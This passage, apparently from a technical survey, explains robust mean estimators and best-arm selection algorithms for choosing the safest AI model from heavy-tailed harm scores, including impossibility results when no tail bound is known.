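At δ = 1%, the standard bound for median-of-means is worse than Chebyshev's bound for the plain average. It becomes better only below about δ = 0.6%. The exact calculation with fewer blocks raises this threshold to about 1.5%. The trimmed-mean row uses the simple variant that Lugosi and Mendelson analyze, which uses half the sample to choose its cutoffs. Its bound is still worse than Chebyshev's at δ = 0.1%, although Oliveira and colleagues prove much smaller constants for large samples.

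Robust estimators have an advantage when the evaluator compares several models. The evaluator picks the safest model if every estimate is off by less than half the gap between the two lowest true means. With five models, the total error probability is at most 1% if each estimate misses its margin with probability at most 0.2%. At that level, Chebyshev's inequality gives the sample mean a margin of 22.4σ/√n, while the margin for median-of-means is 14.1σ/√n. For a fixed total error probability, the Chebyshev margin grows with the square root of the number of models, while the median-of-means margin grows only with the square root of its logarithm. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) extends such guarantees to whole classes of functions whose means the evaluator estimates from the same data.

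A good bound on the variance can greatly reduce the number of scores needed. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) shows that if the variance is at most σ² and the margin Δ is fixed, any estimator's worst-case error probability can fall no faster than exp(−nr) as the number of scores n grows, where r = ½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²). The paper also constructs an estimator that achieves this rate. For a margin of 0.1σ and an error probability of 0.1%, this estimator needs about 1,530 scores, while the standard bounds require about 22,100 for median-of-means and 100,000 for the sample mean. However, it requires σ and the margin as inputs, whereas median-of-means and the trimmed mean need neither.

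### Worst cases and typical errors

All these margins are worst-case bounds. They hold for every distribution with the given variance, including ones that hardly resemble real harm scores, and typical errors are much smaller. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result by Minsker and Strawn for scores with a finite third moment. In large samples, the error of median-of-means is approximately normal, with variance π/2 times that of the sample mean, as long as the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. Its 99% margin is then about 3.2σ/√n instead of the worst-case 12.1σ/√n, compared with 2.6σ/√n for the sample mean. For such scores, median-of-means therefore needs 57% more data than the sample mean for the same precision.

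The sample mean also does well if the aim is a small average error, without special concern for rare large errors. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under $\ell_p$ Norms* (2026) derives the number of blocks from how the error is measured. For ordinary distance, that number is one, so median-of-means is the same as the sample mean, which is optimal for average error.

The limited evidence in these theoretical papers is consistent with this. Oliveira and colleagues compared the sample mean, Catoni's estimator and a trimmed mean on 100 samples of 1,000 values from Student's t distributions. The sample mean was far more erratic than the other two for the heaviest tails, but the three became similar as the tails grew lighter. Trimming caused no bias because these distributions are symmetric, but it would bias estimates from harm scores. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets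 for the best model* (2025) replaces plain averages with robust estimators in tests that identify the best model, and the versions with Catoni's estimator performed about as well as the originals.

### Choosing the confidence level and the number of blocks

Median-of-means doesn't need σ to produce an estimate. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) makes the same point for infinite variance, where the guarantee is weaker and the estimator's only parameter is the number of blocks. But an evaluator still needs a bound on σ or another moment to state the margin in dollars or to know whether it is smaller than half the gap.

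The evaluator must also choose δ in advance. A stricter δ requires more, smaller blocks, so the estimate changes with the confidence level. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this is unavoidable if the evaluator knows only that the variance is finite, because no single estimator can have guarantees this strong at two very different confidence levels for all such distributions.

If the third moment is finite, median-of-means with a number of blocks proportional to √n works for a wide range of confidence levels at once. Lugosi's *Mean estimation* describes another method that works across many confidence levels when the variance is known to within a fixed factor. It computes a median-of-means interval for each level. Starting with the widest interval, it adds progressively narrower ones for as long as they all share a common point, then returns the midpoint of their overlap.

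### Median-of-means under skew

The median of the block averages estimates the median of a block average's distribution, which equals the true mean if the scores are symmetric. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) uses this property to build confidence bounds without knowledge of moments. Harm scores are rarely symmetric, and a block's average, like a whole sample's, usually falls below the true mean.

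Median-of-means underestimates the mean of exponential scores. If the true mean is 1 and each block holds one score, the estimate is the ordinary median, about 0.69. With N scores per block, the median of a block's average is about 1 − 1/(3N), which is 0.6% too low at N = 54. Collecting more blocks of the same size does not reduce this bias, because the estimate converges to the median of a block's average. It converges to the true mean only if the blocks grow.

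This is consistent with the guarantee. The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so the bias is at most σ/√N, half the margin in the proof. But a choice between models can depend on differences much smaller than that margin. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) treats the estimate's distance from its own expected value separately from its distance from the true mean. An estimate can stay very close to its expected value and still be wrong about the true mean.

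The bias is much larger for the Pareto score with a = 1.5 and a true mean of 3. With 2,000 scores in 37 blocks of 54, the median of a block average is about 2.6, and median-of-means falls below 3 in at least 98% of samples, compared with about two-thirds for the plain average.

Suppose a second model always scores 2.8, which makes it safer than the Pareto model. Choosing by sample mean wrongly picks the Pareto model about one time in three, and choosing by median-of-means does so more than four times in five. If the second model always scores 3.2, the Pareto model is safer. Choosing by sample mean then wrongly rejects it about one time in seven, and choosing by median-of-means almost never does. Here median-of-means nearly eliminates this error but makes the more dangerous one, wrongly picking the Pareto model, much more common. The bias can be even worse when most blocks contain no harmful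 output, which a later section examines.

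## Selection algorithms that know a bound on the tail

A guarantee on the error of each model's estimate also guarantees the choice between models if that error is small compared with the gap between them. The procedures in this section differ in how they divide the samples and what they compute from them. For unbounded scores, nearly all their guarantees require a known upper bound on the variance or another moment of every model's scores, which cannot be determined from the sample.

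### Equal sampling

The simplest procedure scores the same number of outputs from each model and picks the model with the lowest estimated mean. If the second-safest model's true mean is Δ above the safest model's, the choice is right whenever every estimate is within Δ/2 of that model's true mean.

With K models, the total error probability stays below δ if each estimate misses that margin with probability at most δ/K. The margin of median-of-means at that level is σ√(32 ln(K/δ)/n). Setting it equal to Δ/2 gives the number of samples per model:

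n = 128σ² ln(K/δ)/Δ².

For five models with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the requirements per model are:

| Tolerated error δ | Median-of-means | Sample mean (Chebyshev) | Sample mean, if the scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 200,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 109,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,400 |

The sample size required for median-of-means is a worst-case figure, so an evaluator whose scores are close to normal would collect about 50 times more data than necessary.

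Glynn and Juneja give an equal-sampling procedure that caps scores instead. It counts any score above the cap as the cap itself, which leaves out less harm than truncation, where such a score counts as zero. If the evaluator knows only a bound c on the mean squared score, the worst-case bias from capping is a quarter of that from truncation at the same level. The worst case for capping is a model that scores zero except for a rare score of twice the cap.

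Their cap for this case is c/(2Δ), and the procedure needs 2c² ln((K−1)/δ)/Δ⁴ samples per model. With c = 1, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the cap is 5 and the requirement is about 88,000 samples. Halving the gap Δ multiplies the requirement by 16, compared with 4 for median-of-means. The difference comes from the proof, which uses only the range of the capped scores and ignores that their variance is much smaller than the range allows.

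### Successive rejects

Equal sampling spends as much on a hopeless model as on the two leaders. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed successive rejects to correct this. The procedure has K − 1 phases and drops one model at the end of each. For a budget of B samples, every model still in the running at the end of phase k has

nₖ = (B − K)/(L·(K + 1 − k))

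samples, rounded up, where L = ½ + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K. For five models and 10,000 samples, L is about 1.78, and the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Score 1,121 outputs from each of the five models and drop the model with the highest average.
2. Score 281 more from each of the remaining four and drop the worst.
3. Score 467 more from each of the remaining three and drop the worst.
4. Score 934 more from each of the last two and choose the one with the lower average.

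The two finalists end up with 2,803 samples each, compared with 2,000 under equal sampling. The evaluator doesn't need to know the gaps or set any parameter.

Suppose the scores of five models lie between 0 and 1, the second-safest model's mean harm score is 0.05 higher than the safest model's, and the other three means are 0.3 higher. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error probability at about 0.7% for equal sampling and 0.09% for successive rejects. If all four means are only 0.05 higher, the bounds are 2.7% for equal sampling and 15% for successive rejects, because the early phases of successive rejects have to separate close models with few samples. With two models, the procedures are the same.

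The proof by Audibert and colleagues uses the range of the scores in only one step, where Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from the true mean. That step fails for heavy-tailed scores, and the error of successive rejects with plain averages then falls only as a power of the budget. An evaluator can replace the average with an estimator that has an exponential guarantee and keep the phases and the rest of the proof.

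### Truncated averages inside the algorithms

Yu, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration of Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs*, designed two algorithms that use truncated averages, one for fixed confidence and one for fixed budget. They assume a finite moment of some order p above 1, so the variance may be infinite. They prove guarantees for both algorithms and test both on synthetic and financial data.

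Glynn and Juneja describe a fixed-confidence procedure of this kind in detail. It combines the capped average with successive elimination, a method by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour. In each round, the evaluator scores one more output from every remaining model and recomputes the estimates. If u bounds the mean squared score, the margin of error after m rounds is

2.5√(u ln(3.3m²K/δ)/m).

The evaluator drops any model whose estimate exceeds the lowest estimate by at least twice this margin, and stops when one model is left. Because the evaluator checks after every round, the logarithm includes the factor m², which makes the margins hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as they hold, the procedure never drops the safest model.

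Successive elimination doesn't require the evaluator to know the gap in advance, unlike equal sampling with the formula above. With five models, u = 1 and δ = 5%, the margin takes fewer than 10,000 rounds to become small enough to eliminate a model that trails by 0.5. For a model that trails by 0.1, it takes about 310,000 rounds, five times as many as equal sampling with median-of-means needs when the gap is known.

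The usual truncation threshold depends on δ, which a fixed-budget evaluator does not have. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) avoids this problem with a version of successive rejects that uses truncated averages and sets the threshold for n samples to n^q, for some q between 0 and 1. With q = ½, the threshold in the example above is about 33 at the end of the first phase and 53 at the end of the last. The rule needs neither δ nor a moment bound, but it does depend on the unit of measurement. A threshold of 53 means $53 if the scores are in dollars and 53 cents if they are in cents. Any fixed unit works eventually because the threshold keeps rising, but at a few thousand samples the choice of unit can affect which losses are truncated.

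### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the minimum number of samples

Agrawal and colleagues first derive a lower bound on the number of samples any δ-correct procedure must use, then construct a procedure that comes close to that bound.

Their measure of difficulty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P, Q) is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) when x comes from P. It measures the average evidence that one sample from P provides against the hypothesis that it came from Q. If a model gives unsafe outputs 1% of the time and the hypothesized rate is 2%, the divergence is 0.0031 per output. Accumulating evidence of 3, a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1, takes about 960 outputs on average.

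A safety evaluator worries that the model that looks safest has a higher mean than it seems to, and its true distribution could be any that the assumptions permit, not just one alternative Q. KL_inf(P, x) covers all these alternatives by taking the smallest divergence from P to any distribution that obeys the known moment bound and has its mean at x or further away from P's mean. A small value means that the model is hard to distinguish from one whose mean is x.

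Take a model that always scores zero, and ask how hard it is to rule out a mean harm of 0.1. If the moment of order 1+ε is at most 1, the alternative that is hardest to rule out is zero except for one rare, large score:

| ε | Size of the rare score | How often it occurs | Harmless outputs needed to rule it out at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
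| 0.2 | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |

A weaker moment bound allows the same mean harm to come from a rarer event, which a sample is more likely to miss. Without any bound, the event can be arbitrarily rare, which leads to the impossibility result in the next section.

The lower bound follows from a comparison of two worlds. In the first, model 1 is safest. In the second, the distributions differ just enough that another model is at least as safe. A δ-correct procedure must nearly always name model 1 in the first world and must not do so in the second, so its samples have to tell the worlds apart. A known inequality by Kaufmann and colleagues turns this into a requirement. The expected number of samples from each model, times that model's divergence between the two worlds, must add up to at least ln(1/(2.4δ)). Since this holds for every such second world, the expected total number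 of samples is at least

ln(1/(2.4δ))/V,

where V is the smallest value of t₁·KL_inf(P₁, x) + tⱼ·KL_inf(Pⱼ, x) over all rivals j and all meeting points x, with the shares t of the budget chosen to make that value as large as possible. This has the same form as the error exponent for light-tailed sample means, with KL_inf in place of the rate functions. At the best shares, every rival is equally hard to rule out, so the closest rivals receive the most samples.

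### An algorithm that approaches the minimum

The best shares depend on the true distributions, which the evaluator does not know. The algorithm by Agrawal and colleagues estimates them as it goes. Translated from rewards to harm, it repeats these steps:

1. Treat each model's scores so far as if they were its true distribution, and compute the best shares from them.
2. Check whether the evidence is sufficient to stop.
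3. If it isn't, draw another batch. Models with fewer samples than about the square root of the total come first, and the computed shares determine the rest.

The stopping check takes the model with the lowest average harm and considers the harm distributions that obey the moment bound but under which that model is not the safest. It finds the ones most compatible with the data. The evidence against them is a sum of KL_inf values, each multiplied by the corresponding sample size. When this sum exceeds ln(1/δ) plus some slower-growing terms, the algorithm stops and names the leading model. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the procedure is δ-correct and that, with suitably small batches, its expected sample size divided by the lower bound tends to 1 as δ goes to zero.

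The algorithm ultimately chooses the model with the best sample mean, without using median-of-means or simple truncation. The moment bound affects only how the samples are divided and when the lead counts as convincing. An evaluator who wants a certified answer under heavy tails can therefore still rank models by their sample means.

Values of δ used in practice are far from the limit of zero, though. The paper tests the algorithm on four Pareto distributions with tail index 4, means between 1.0 and 2.5, and a bound of 9 on the mean square. The algorithm needed 28 times as many samples as the lower bound at δ = 0.001 and still 16 times as many at δ = 10⁻⁸. Much of this excess comes from the threshold, which with four models includes a term of at least 10 ln n. That term is 115 at n = 100,000, whereas ln(1/δ) is only 6.9 at δ = 0.001.

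Computation adds to the cost. In the same test, finding the best shares once took roughly 1,854 seconds plus 0.6 seconds for each sample collected so far. At δ = 0.01, the batch size with the lowest total cost was about 30,000 when samples were almost free and about 4,000 when they were expensive. If human experts scored every output in a language-model evaluation, half an hour of computing per batch would be a minor expense, but collecting thousands of scores per batch would be a major one.

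In *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021) compare KL_inf with truncation in the related problem where every reward collected along the way counts. For each arm, they compute the highest mean among distributions that obey the moment bound and lie close to the observed scores in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that the usual confidence interval around a truncated mean contains the interval built this way, so truncation wastes some of the information in the moment bound. In their simulations, the KL_inf algorithm also lost considerably less reward than the algorithm by Bubeck and colleagues with truncated means. Recomputing the intervals after every sample takes time proportional to the square of the sample size. Recomputing them in batches that grow with the sample takes almost linear time but worsens performance by a constant factor.

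### The cost of infinite variance

When the scores have finite variance, halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed, as it does for normal scores. Bubeck and colleagues found it surprising that stronger assumptions about the tail do not improve this rate.

When the variance is infinite, the rate gets worse. If the moment of order 1+ε is at most u, the error margin of the truncated mean is 4u^(1/(1+ε))·(ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). Setting it equal to Δ/2, with δ/K in place of δ, gives

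n = u^(1/ε)·(8/Δ)^((1+ε)/ε)·ln(K/δ)

samples per model. The number of samples therefore grows as Δ to the power −(1+ε)/ε, and halving the gap multiplies it by 4 at ε = 1, by 8 at ε = 0.5 and by 64 at ε = 0.2. Median-of-means has the same exponent.

A better estimator cannot improve the exponent. Bubeck and colleagues prove this with an example that translates to two models whose harm scores are zero except for a rare harmful output of size 1/γ, where γ = (2Δ)^(1/ε). The more dangerous model produces that output twice as often. Its mean is 2Δ and the safer model's is Δ, and both models have a moment of order 1+ε of at most 1. The models differ only in how often the harmful output occurs, so if it occurs a few times in 100,000 uses, no calculation on a sample of 1,000 can recover the difference.

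Their theorem concerns the problem in which rewards count along the way. Putting the same pair of models into the inequality behind the lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues gives the minimum for selection. For a gap of 0.1 and δ = 5%:

| ε | Size of the harmful output | Frequency in the safer and the more dangerous model | Fewest samples from the safer model, on average | Samples per model that the truncated-mean formula requires |
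|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2% and 4% | 330 | 24,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4% and 0.8% | 1,700 | 1.9 million |
| 0.2 | 3,125 | 0.0032% and 0.0064% | 216,000 | 970 billion |

The last two columns grow with the same power of 1/Δ, so the bounds match in how the required number of samples scales with the gap. But the constant also depends on ε, and at ε = 0.2 the factor 8^((1+ε)/ε) alone is 262,144. The bounds therefore give little information about the actual number of samples needed when ε is small.

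The formula can also be far too pessimistic for a particular distribution. One example is the earlier Pareto score with a = 1.5 and a mean of 3, compared with a rival that always scores 3.3. Choosing by sample mean picks the wrong model about 1% of the time with 370,000 samples, according to the one-large-score approximation. For two models and the same δ, the truncated-mean formula requires about 360 million samples per model, even if the evaluator picks the most favourable ε and knows the moment exactly. It requires so many because it must hold for every distribution with that moment, including ones as sparse as the pairs in the table.

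### Where a moment bound could come from

A capped scale supplies a bound automatically, such as the variance limit of 0.25 for scores from 0 to 1. But the cap also gives the plain average an exponential guarantee. For scores between 0 and b, Glynn and Juneja show that equal sampling with sample means needs only

n = 2b² ln((K−1)/δ)/Δ²

samples per model. With five models, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 5% on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 880, whereas the median-of-means formula with a variance of 0.25 requires about 15,000. So in the case where the bound is easiest to get, the proofs favour the sample mean.

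Median-of-means can have the better guarantee if the cap is very high and the evaluator has separate evidence that the variance is much smaller. An AI agent that handles payments might be unable to spend more than $1 million on any one task, which caps the direct loss. Suppose the evaluator also knew that the standard deviation was at most $100, although this would be difficult to justify. For a gap of $10 and δ = 5%, the median-of-means formula would then require 59,000 samples per model. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the cap and the variance, gives about 620,000 for the sample mean. With a cap of $10,000 it gives about 9,800, so the sample mean again has the better guarantee.

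In simulation research, analysts can sometimes derive such a figure from the model itself. Glynn and Juneja mention techniques based on Lyapunov functions, which bound a system's long-run behaviour from its rules. This works for a simulated queue or communications network because the analyst wrote the rules. Nobody has comparable rules for the damage that a language model's output causes after a user acts on it. If an agent deletes a customer database or publishes private records, the losses can depend on who is affected and what they do next. An open-ended estimate of those losses has no cap from which to derive a moment bound.

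Estimating the moment from the same scores is circular. For the Pareto score with a = 1.5, the moment of order 1.25 is 6. The scores raised to the power 1.25 follow a Pareto distribution with a heavier tail, of index 1.2, and in large samples the average of these powers falls below 6 about five times in six. An evaluator who uses that average as the bound will usually set it too low, and the guarantee no longer applies.

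Adding a generous safety factor to the bound u greatly increases the number of samples needed when the tail is heavy. In the truncated-mean formula, that number is proportional to u^(1/ε), so doubling u doubles it at ε = 1, quadruples it at ε = 0.5 and multiplies it by 32 at ε = 0.2.

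## What no algorithm can do without a bound on the tail

If an evaluator knows no bound on any moment of the harm scores, no way of dividing or analyzing the samples can guarantee a stated probability of picking the safest model. This is because an event too rare to appear in the sample can account for most of a model's mean harm.

### An event that the sample misses

Suppose model A always scores 5 and model B's scores have a mean of 1, so B is safer. Now suppose each of B's outputs instead has a probability p of one in a million of causing a harm of M = 10 million, and otherwise its score follows the same distribution as before. B's mean rises by about pM = 10, to about 11, so B becomes the more harmful model.

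Until the event occurs, scores from the altered model look exactly like scores from the original. The chance that n samples contain no such event is (1−p)ⁿ, which is 99% for 10,000 samples and 90% for 100,000.

A procedure with a 5% error limit must choose the original B at least 95% of the time and the altered B at most 5% of the time. If it takes at most n samples from B, it chooses the altered B with probability at least 0.95(1−p)ⁿ, because it behaves the same on both versions when the event does not occur. Keeping this probability to at most 5% requires at least 2.9 million samples from B.

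A procedure that decides when to stop while sampling may need fewer samples on average, but the inequality by Kaufmann and colleagues from the previous section still applies. The divergence of the original B from the altered one is −ln(1−p), or almost exactly p, and ln(1/(2.4δ)) is 2.12 at δ = 5%. The average number of samples from B is therefore at least 2.12/p, or about 2.1 million.

Nothing limits how rare the event can be, as long as M grows to match. Each of these events adds 10 to the mean:

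| Probability p | Size M | Chance that 10,000 samples include the event | Fewest samples from B, on average, at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 63% | 21,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 1% | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion | 0.01% | 212 million |

Every row of the last column describes how long the procedure samples when B is the original, harmless version. A procedure with the guarantee must satisfy all rows at once, including those with even smaller p, so its average sampling time in that case is infinite. Letting p shrink to zero also gives a stronger conclusion, that the procedure stops and correctly names B in at most 5% of runs. It wrongly names A in at most another 5%, so at least 90% of runs never stop.

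A known bound on the tail prevents this construction. If the mean squared score is at most u, then pM² is at most u, and an event that adds Δ to the mean must have probability at least Δ²/u. The evaluator must know the bound, not just that one exists, because the altered model B still has a finite variance, and even a largest possible score if the original had one.

### The impossibility theorems

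Agrawal and colleagues proved the general result for fixed confidence, which they believe was the first of its kind for best-arm identification. It applies when, for every distribution in the collection the evaluator considers possible, the collection also contains distributions that are arbitrarily close to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence but have arbitrarily high means. Any δ-correct algorithm for such a collection needs an infinite expected number of samples on every problem, even the easy ones. The condition holds for the collection of all distributions with a finite moment of some given order. It also holds for the collection of all light-tailed distributions without an upper limit, so assuming light tails is not enough to make the expected number of samples finite.

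The theorem is about finding the arm with the highest mean reward. Its infinite sampling requirement applies to every arm except the best, because any of them might have a rare, enormous reward that would make its mean the highest. For harm scores, the requirement applies instead to the model that looks safest, because a rare, enormous harm in that model would change the answer. The same harm in one of the worse models would only confirm that it is worse.

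*Ordinal optimization* (Glynn and Juneja, 2015) studies the smallest mean directly and reaches the same conclusion for two populations. The expected number of samples from the safer population grows faster than any multiple of ln(1/δ), even if the evaluator knows in advance that the true means differ by at least some amount and the procedure has to meet its error target only in the limit of small δ.

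Statisticians had known a related result since 1956, when Bahadur and Savage showed that no useful test of a mean exists if the tester knows only that the mean is finite. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists the three conditions on the set of possible distributions: each has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of one of them, and every mixture of two of them also belongs to the set. Under these conditions, a test that rejects the hypothesis "the mean is zero" at most 5% of the time when it is true also rejects it at most 5% of the time when the mean is 100 or any other value. This is because a distribution with a mean of 100 can be mixed with a one-in-a-billion share of another whose mean is about −100 billion. The mixture has a mean of zero, but a sample of ordinary size almost never shows the difference.

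Chen's notes state that, without a bound on the tail, there is no nontrivial upper confidence bound on the mean of scores that cannot fall below zero. By the added-event argument, a 95% upper bound that is valid for every distribution of such scores must be infinite in at least 95% of samples. Nontrivial lower bounds are still possible, because harm observed in the sample is evidence of a high mean. An evaluator without a tail bound can therefore show that a model's mean harm is above some level, but cannot rule out that it is far higher.

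### A fixed budget

With a fixed budget, the number of samples is always finite, so the limitation appears in the error probability instead. An algorithm is consistent on a set of problems if its error probability goes to zero on each of them as the budget grows. Kagrecha and colleagues consider algorithms that are consistent on every problem in which some moment of order above 1 is finite. They prove that if the better of two models has a power-law tail, the error probability of any such algorithm falls more slowly than exponentially.

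The proof of the fixed-budget bound needs a different alteration because it uses the divergence in the other direction, which measures how quickly data from the altered model would rule out the original. If the original model could never cause a harm of 10 million, a single harm of that size would rule it out, and the divergence would be infinite. The altered model must therefore produce only harms that the original could also produce, but produce the largest ones more often.

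Suppose one model's harm scores follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5, minimum 1 and mean 3, while a rival always scores 3.2. The first model has a one in a billion chance of a harm above one million. Making such harms about 100 times as likely raises its mean to 3.3, so the rival becomes the safer model. The altered distribution's divergence from the original is only about 4 × 10⁻⁷. In the long run, every consistent algorithm therefore needs at least about 1.9 million more samples each time it halves its probability of error on the original problem. Altering the tail further out raises this number without limit.

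The fixed-confidence theorem applies even to light-tailed scores, but the fixed-budget theorem applies only when the model under evaluation has heavy-tailed scores. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that some algorithms achieve an error that falls exponentially on all light-tailed problems.

The theorem also implies that an algorithm tuned to a known moment bound must be inconsistent on at least one problem that violates the bound. Its error falls exponentially on every problem that satisfies the bound, including some with power-law tails, and the theorem shows that no algorithm can do this and also be consistent on all other problems.

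Capping scores can fail completely when the assumed bound is wrong. Suppose an evaluator compares the same Pareto model with a rival that always scores 2.8, and wrongly assumes that no model's mean squared score exceeds 20. For a gap of 0.2, the capping rule from the previous section gives a cap of 50. The Pareto model's capped mean is then 2.72, which is below the rival's 2.8. As the evaluator collects more data, the capped average approaches 2.72, so the probability of picking the more harmful model approaches 100%. An evaluator using the plain average would eventually choose correctly.

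### Thresholds and blocks that grow

Kagrecha and colleagues avoid this failure by letting the threshold or the block size grow with the sample. Their truncated mean uses the threshold n^q from the previous section, and their median-of-means puts n^q scores in each block. As the threshold or block size grows, the bias eventually falls below half the gap, whatever the true tail. Combined with successive rejects, both estimators are consistent on every problem with a finite moment of order above 1. For a total budget of T samples, their error probability is at most of order exp(−γT^(1−q)), where γ depends on the problem. This bound shrinks more slowly than an exponential in T but much faster than the power law for plain averages.

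The guarantee applies only above a certain budget, which depends on the unknown tail and gap. With a smaller q, the error falls faster as the budget grows, but the guarantee begins at a larger budget. The following figures come from the paper's bound for truncated means with two models, a gap of 0.2 and mean squared scores of at most 20. An evaluator needs the larger of the two budgets in each row.

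| q | Budget from which the guarantee applies | Budget at which the error bound reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37 billion | 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 170,000 |
| 0.55 | 790,000 | 620,000 |
| 0.9 | 5,300 | 10²⁵ |

The best value here is close to 0.55, but finding it requires knowing the moment bound and the gap, which the method was meant to avoid. With infinite variance, the starting budget becomes impractically large. It exceeds 10²⁰ for the Pareto score's moment of order 1.25, a gap of 0.2 and q = 0.5.

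These budgets come from a proof that covers every distribution, so a particular model may need far fewer samples. Even so, the Pareto model's truncated mean stays below 2.8 until the threshold passes 225. The threshold reaches that level after about 51,000 samples from that model with q = 0.5, and after about 70 million with q = 0.3. Until then, an evaluator who compares this estimate with the rival's 2.8 will usually pick the more harmful model.

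An evaluator who has a rough idea of the tail can shorten the delay. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest adding T^q, with a small q, to the threshold implied by the believed moment bound. In the example with a mean squared score of at most 20, this gives 1,200 + T^q. The guarantee applies almost from the start if the belief is right, and the algorithm remains consistent if it is wrong, because the threshold still grows. They recommend the same addition for block sizes. It does little harm when the belief is right, so anyone who uses a truncated mean with an uncertain bound has good reason to include it.

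### Estimating the difficulty from the data

A moment bound estimated from the same scores is unreliable, as the previous section explained. Using the scores collected so far to decide how many more to collect can also fail, even when the scores are light-tailed.

For such scores, the sample mean's probability of error falls like exp(−nI) for some rate I, so ln(1/δ)/I samples would be enough if the evaluator knew I. Glynn and Juneja examined what happens when the evaluator estimates I instead.

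In the first example, the difference between two models' scores takes only two values, b and −b, and one model does better on 55% of prompts. The evaluator uses ln(1/δ) prompts to estimate this rate, then uses the estimate to decide how many more to draw. By chance, the first batch sometimes makes the comparison look much easier than it is, and the evaluator then draws too few. For small δ, the true error probability is at least about δ^0.105, so making δ a thousand times smaller only roughly halves this lower bound.

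In the second example, the evaluator estimates the error probability from the same samples it uses to compare the models. One model's harm is exponential with a mean of 1, and the other's is always 0.96, so the constant model is slightly safer. After 5 ln(1/δ) samples, the evaluator stops if the estimated error probability is below δ. The chance of stopping at this first check and picking the wrong model is about δ^0.63, far above δ when δ is small. This happens when the sample contains too few of the larger harms, which lowers the exponential model's average and makes its scores look less variable, so the evaluator becomes more confident in the wrong choice.

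Heavy tails make the problem worse. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, describe the order of the finite moment and the bound on that moment as the hardest quantities to infer from limited data, because they concern how often rare events occur and how large they are. Using the wrong order also changes the power of n at which the error shrinks, not just a constant factor.

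### Visible tails

Even if no guarantee is possible without assumptions, one may still be possible under an assumption weaker than a numerical moment bound. Researchers have studied this mainly for cumulative regret, the total reward a learner loses over T rounds by not always choosing the best arm. In an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Genalti and Metelli asked what regret is achievable without knowing the tail, which algorithms achieve it, and whether some best assumption restores the rates possible when the tail is known.

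They answered the first two parts in a 2026 paper. When rewards have finite variance but no known bound on it, the best worst-case regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is about ten times as much regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. A simple algorithm achieves this rate by sampling all arms for a while and then committing to the one with the best median-of-means. However, lowering worst-case regret raises regret on easy problems. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T uniformly over all tails with a finite moment of some order above 1.

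The condition that Do and Nguyen use for trimmed means, which they call visibility, addresses the third part. Leave out any set of rewards with a total probability p of at most q. Let b be the amount by which leaving them out lowers the mean (slightly rescaled), and let v be the variance of the remaining rewards multiplied by 1 − p. The distribution is visible with constants a and q if

b ≤ a√(pv)

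for every such set. Here √(pv) is roughly the standard error of the average at a sample size of 1/p. A learner who widens the usual margin of error by a factor that depends on a therefore also allows for rewards that have not yet appeared.

The Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5 and mean 3 has this property when its values are rewards. Its largest millionth contributes 0.03 to the mean, and √(pv) is about 0.017, a ratio of 1.8. If an ordinary reward with a standard deviation of 1 also has a one-in-a-million chance of an extra 10 million, the largest millionth contributes 10 to the mean and √(pv) is 0.001, a ratio of 10,000.

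Do and Nguyen prove that this condition on the best arm essentially determines whether the known-tail rates are achievable. Given a and q, their algorithm achieves those rates up to constants. Any strategy with such rates has much larger regret, growing as a power of T, when the best arm's distribution violates the corresponding condition. But the user must now know a and q instead of the moment bound. The data cannot confirm these constants, because for any given a, adding an event too rare to be noticed can violate the condition. If the constants are unknown, no strategy has logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm. A strategy that loosens the assumed constants over time comes close, with regret that exceeds the logarithmic rate by a factor that grows without limit but as slowly as one likes.

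The result does not carry over unchanged to choosing a safe model, partly because the visibility condition restricts the wrong side of the distribution. A learner who collects rewards may abandon an arm before its large payouts appear, and the condition limits how much can stay hidden in this way. A safety evaluator worries instead about losses that have not yet appeared, which the condition does not limit.

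In an example from Do and Nguyen, restated here in terms of harm, model B scores zero nine times in ten, but its other scores have such a heavy tail that no moment of order above 1 is finite. Its mean is 0.54, and its rival always scores 0.54 − Δ, where Δ is a small gap. B is therefore the more harmful model, though it usually looks safer. Both models satisfy the visibility condition with a = 0, but any algorithm with logarithmic regret on all problems of this kind must sample B a number of times proportional to e^(0.27/Δ)/Δ² for small gaps. By this formula, reducing the gap from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples by about three million.

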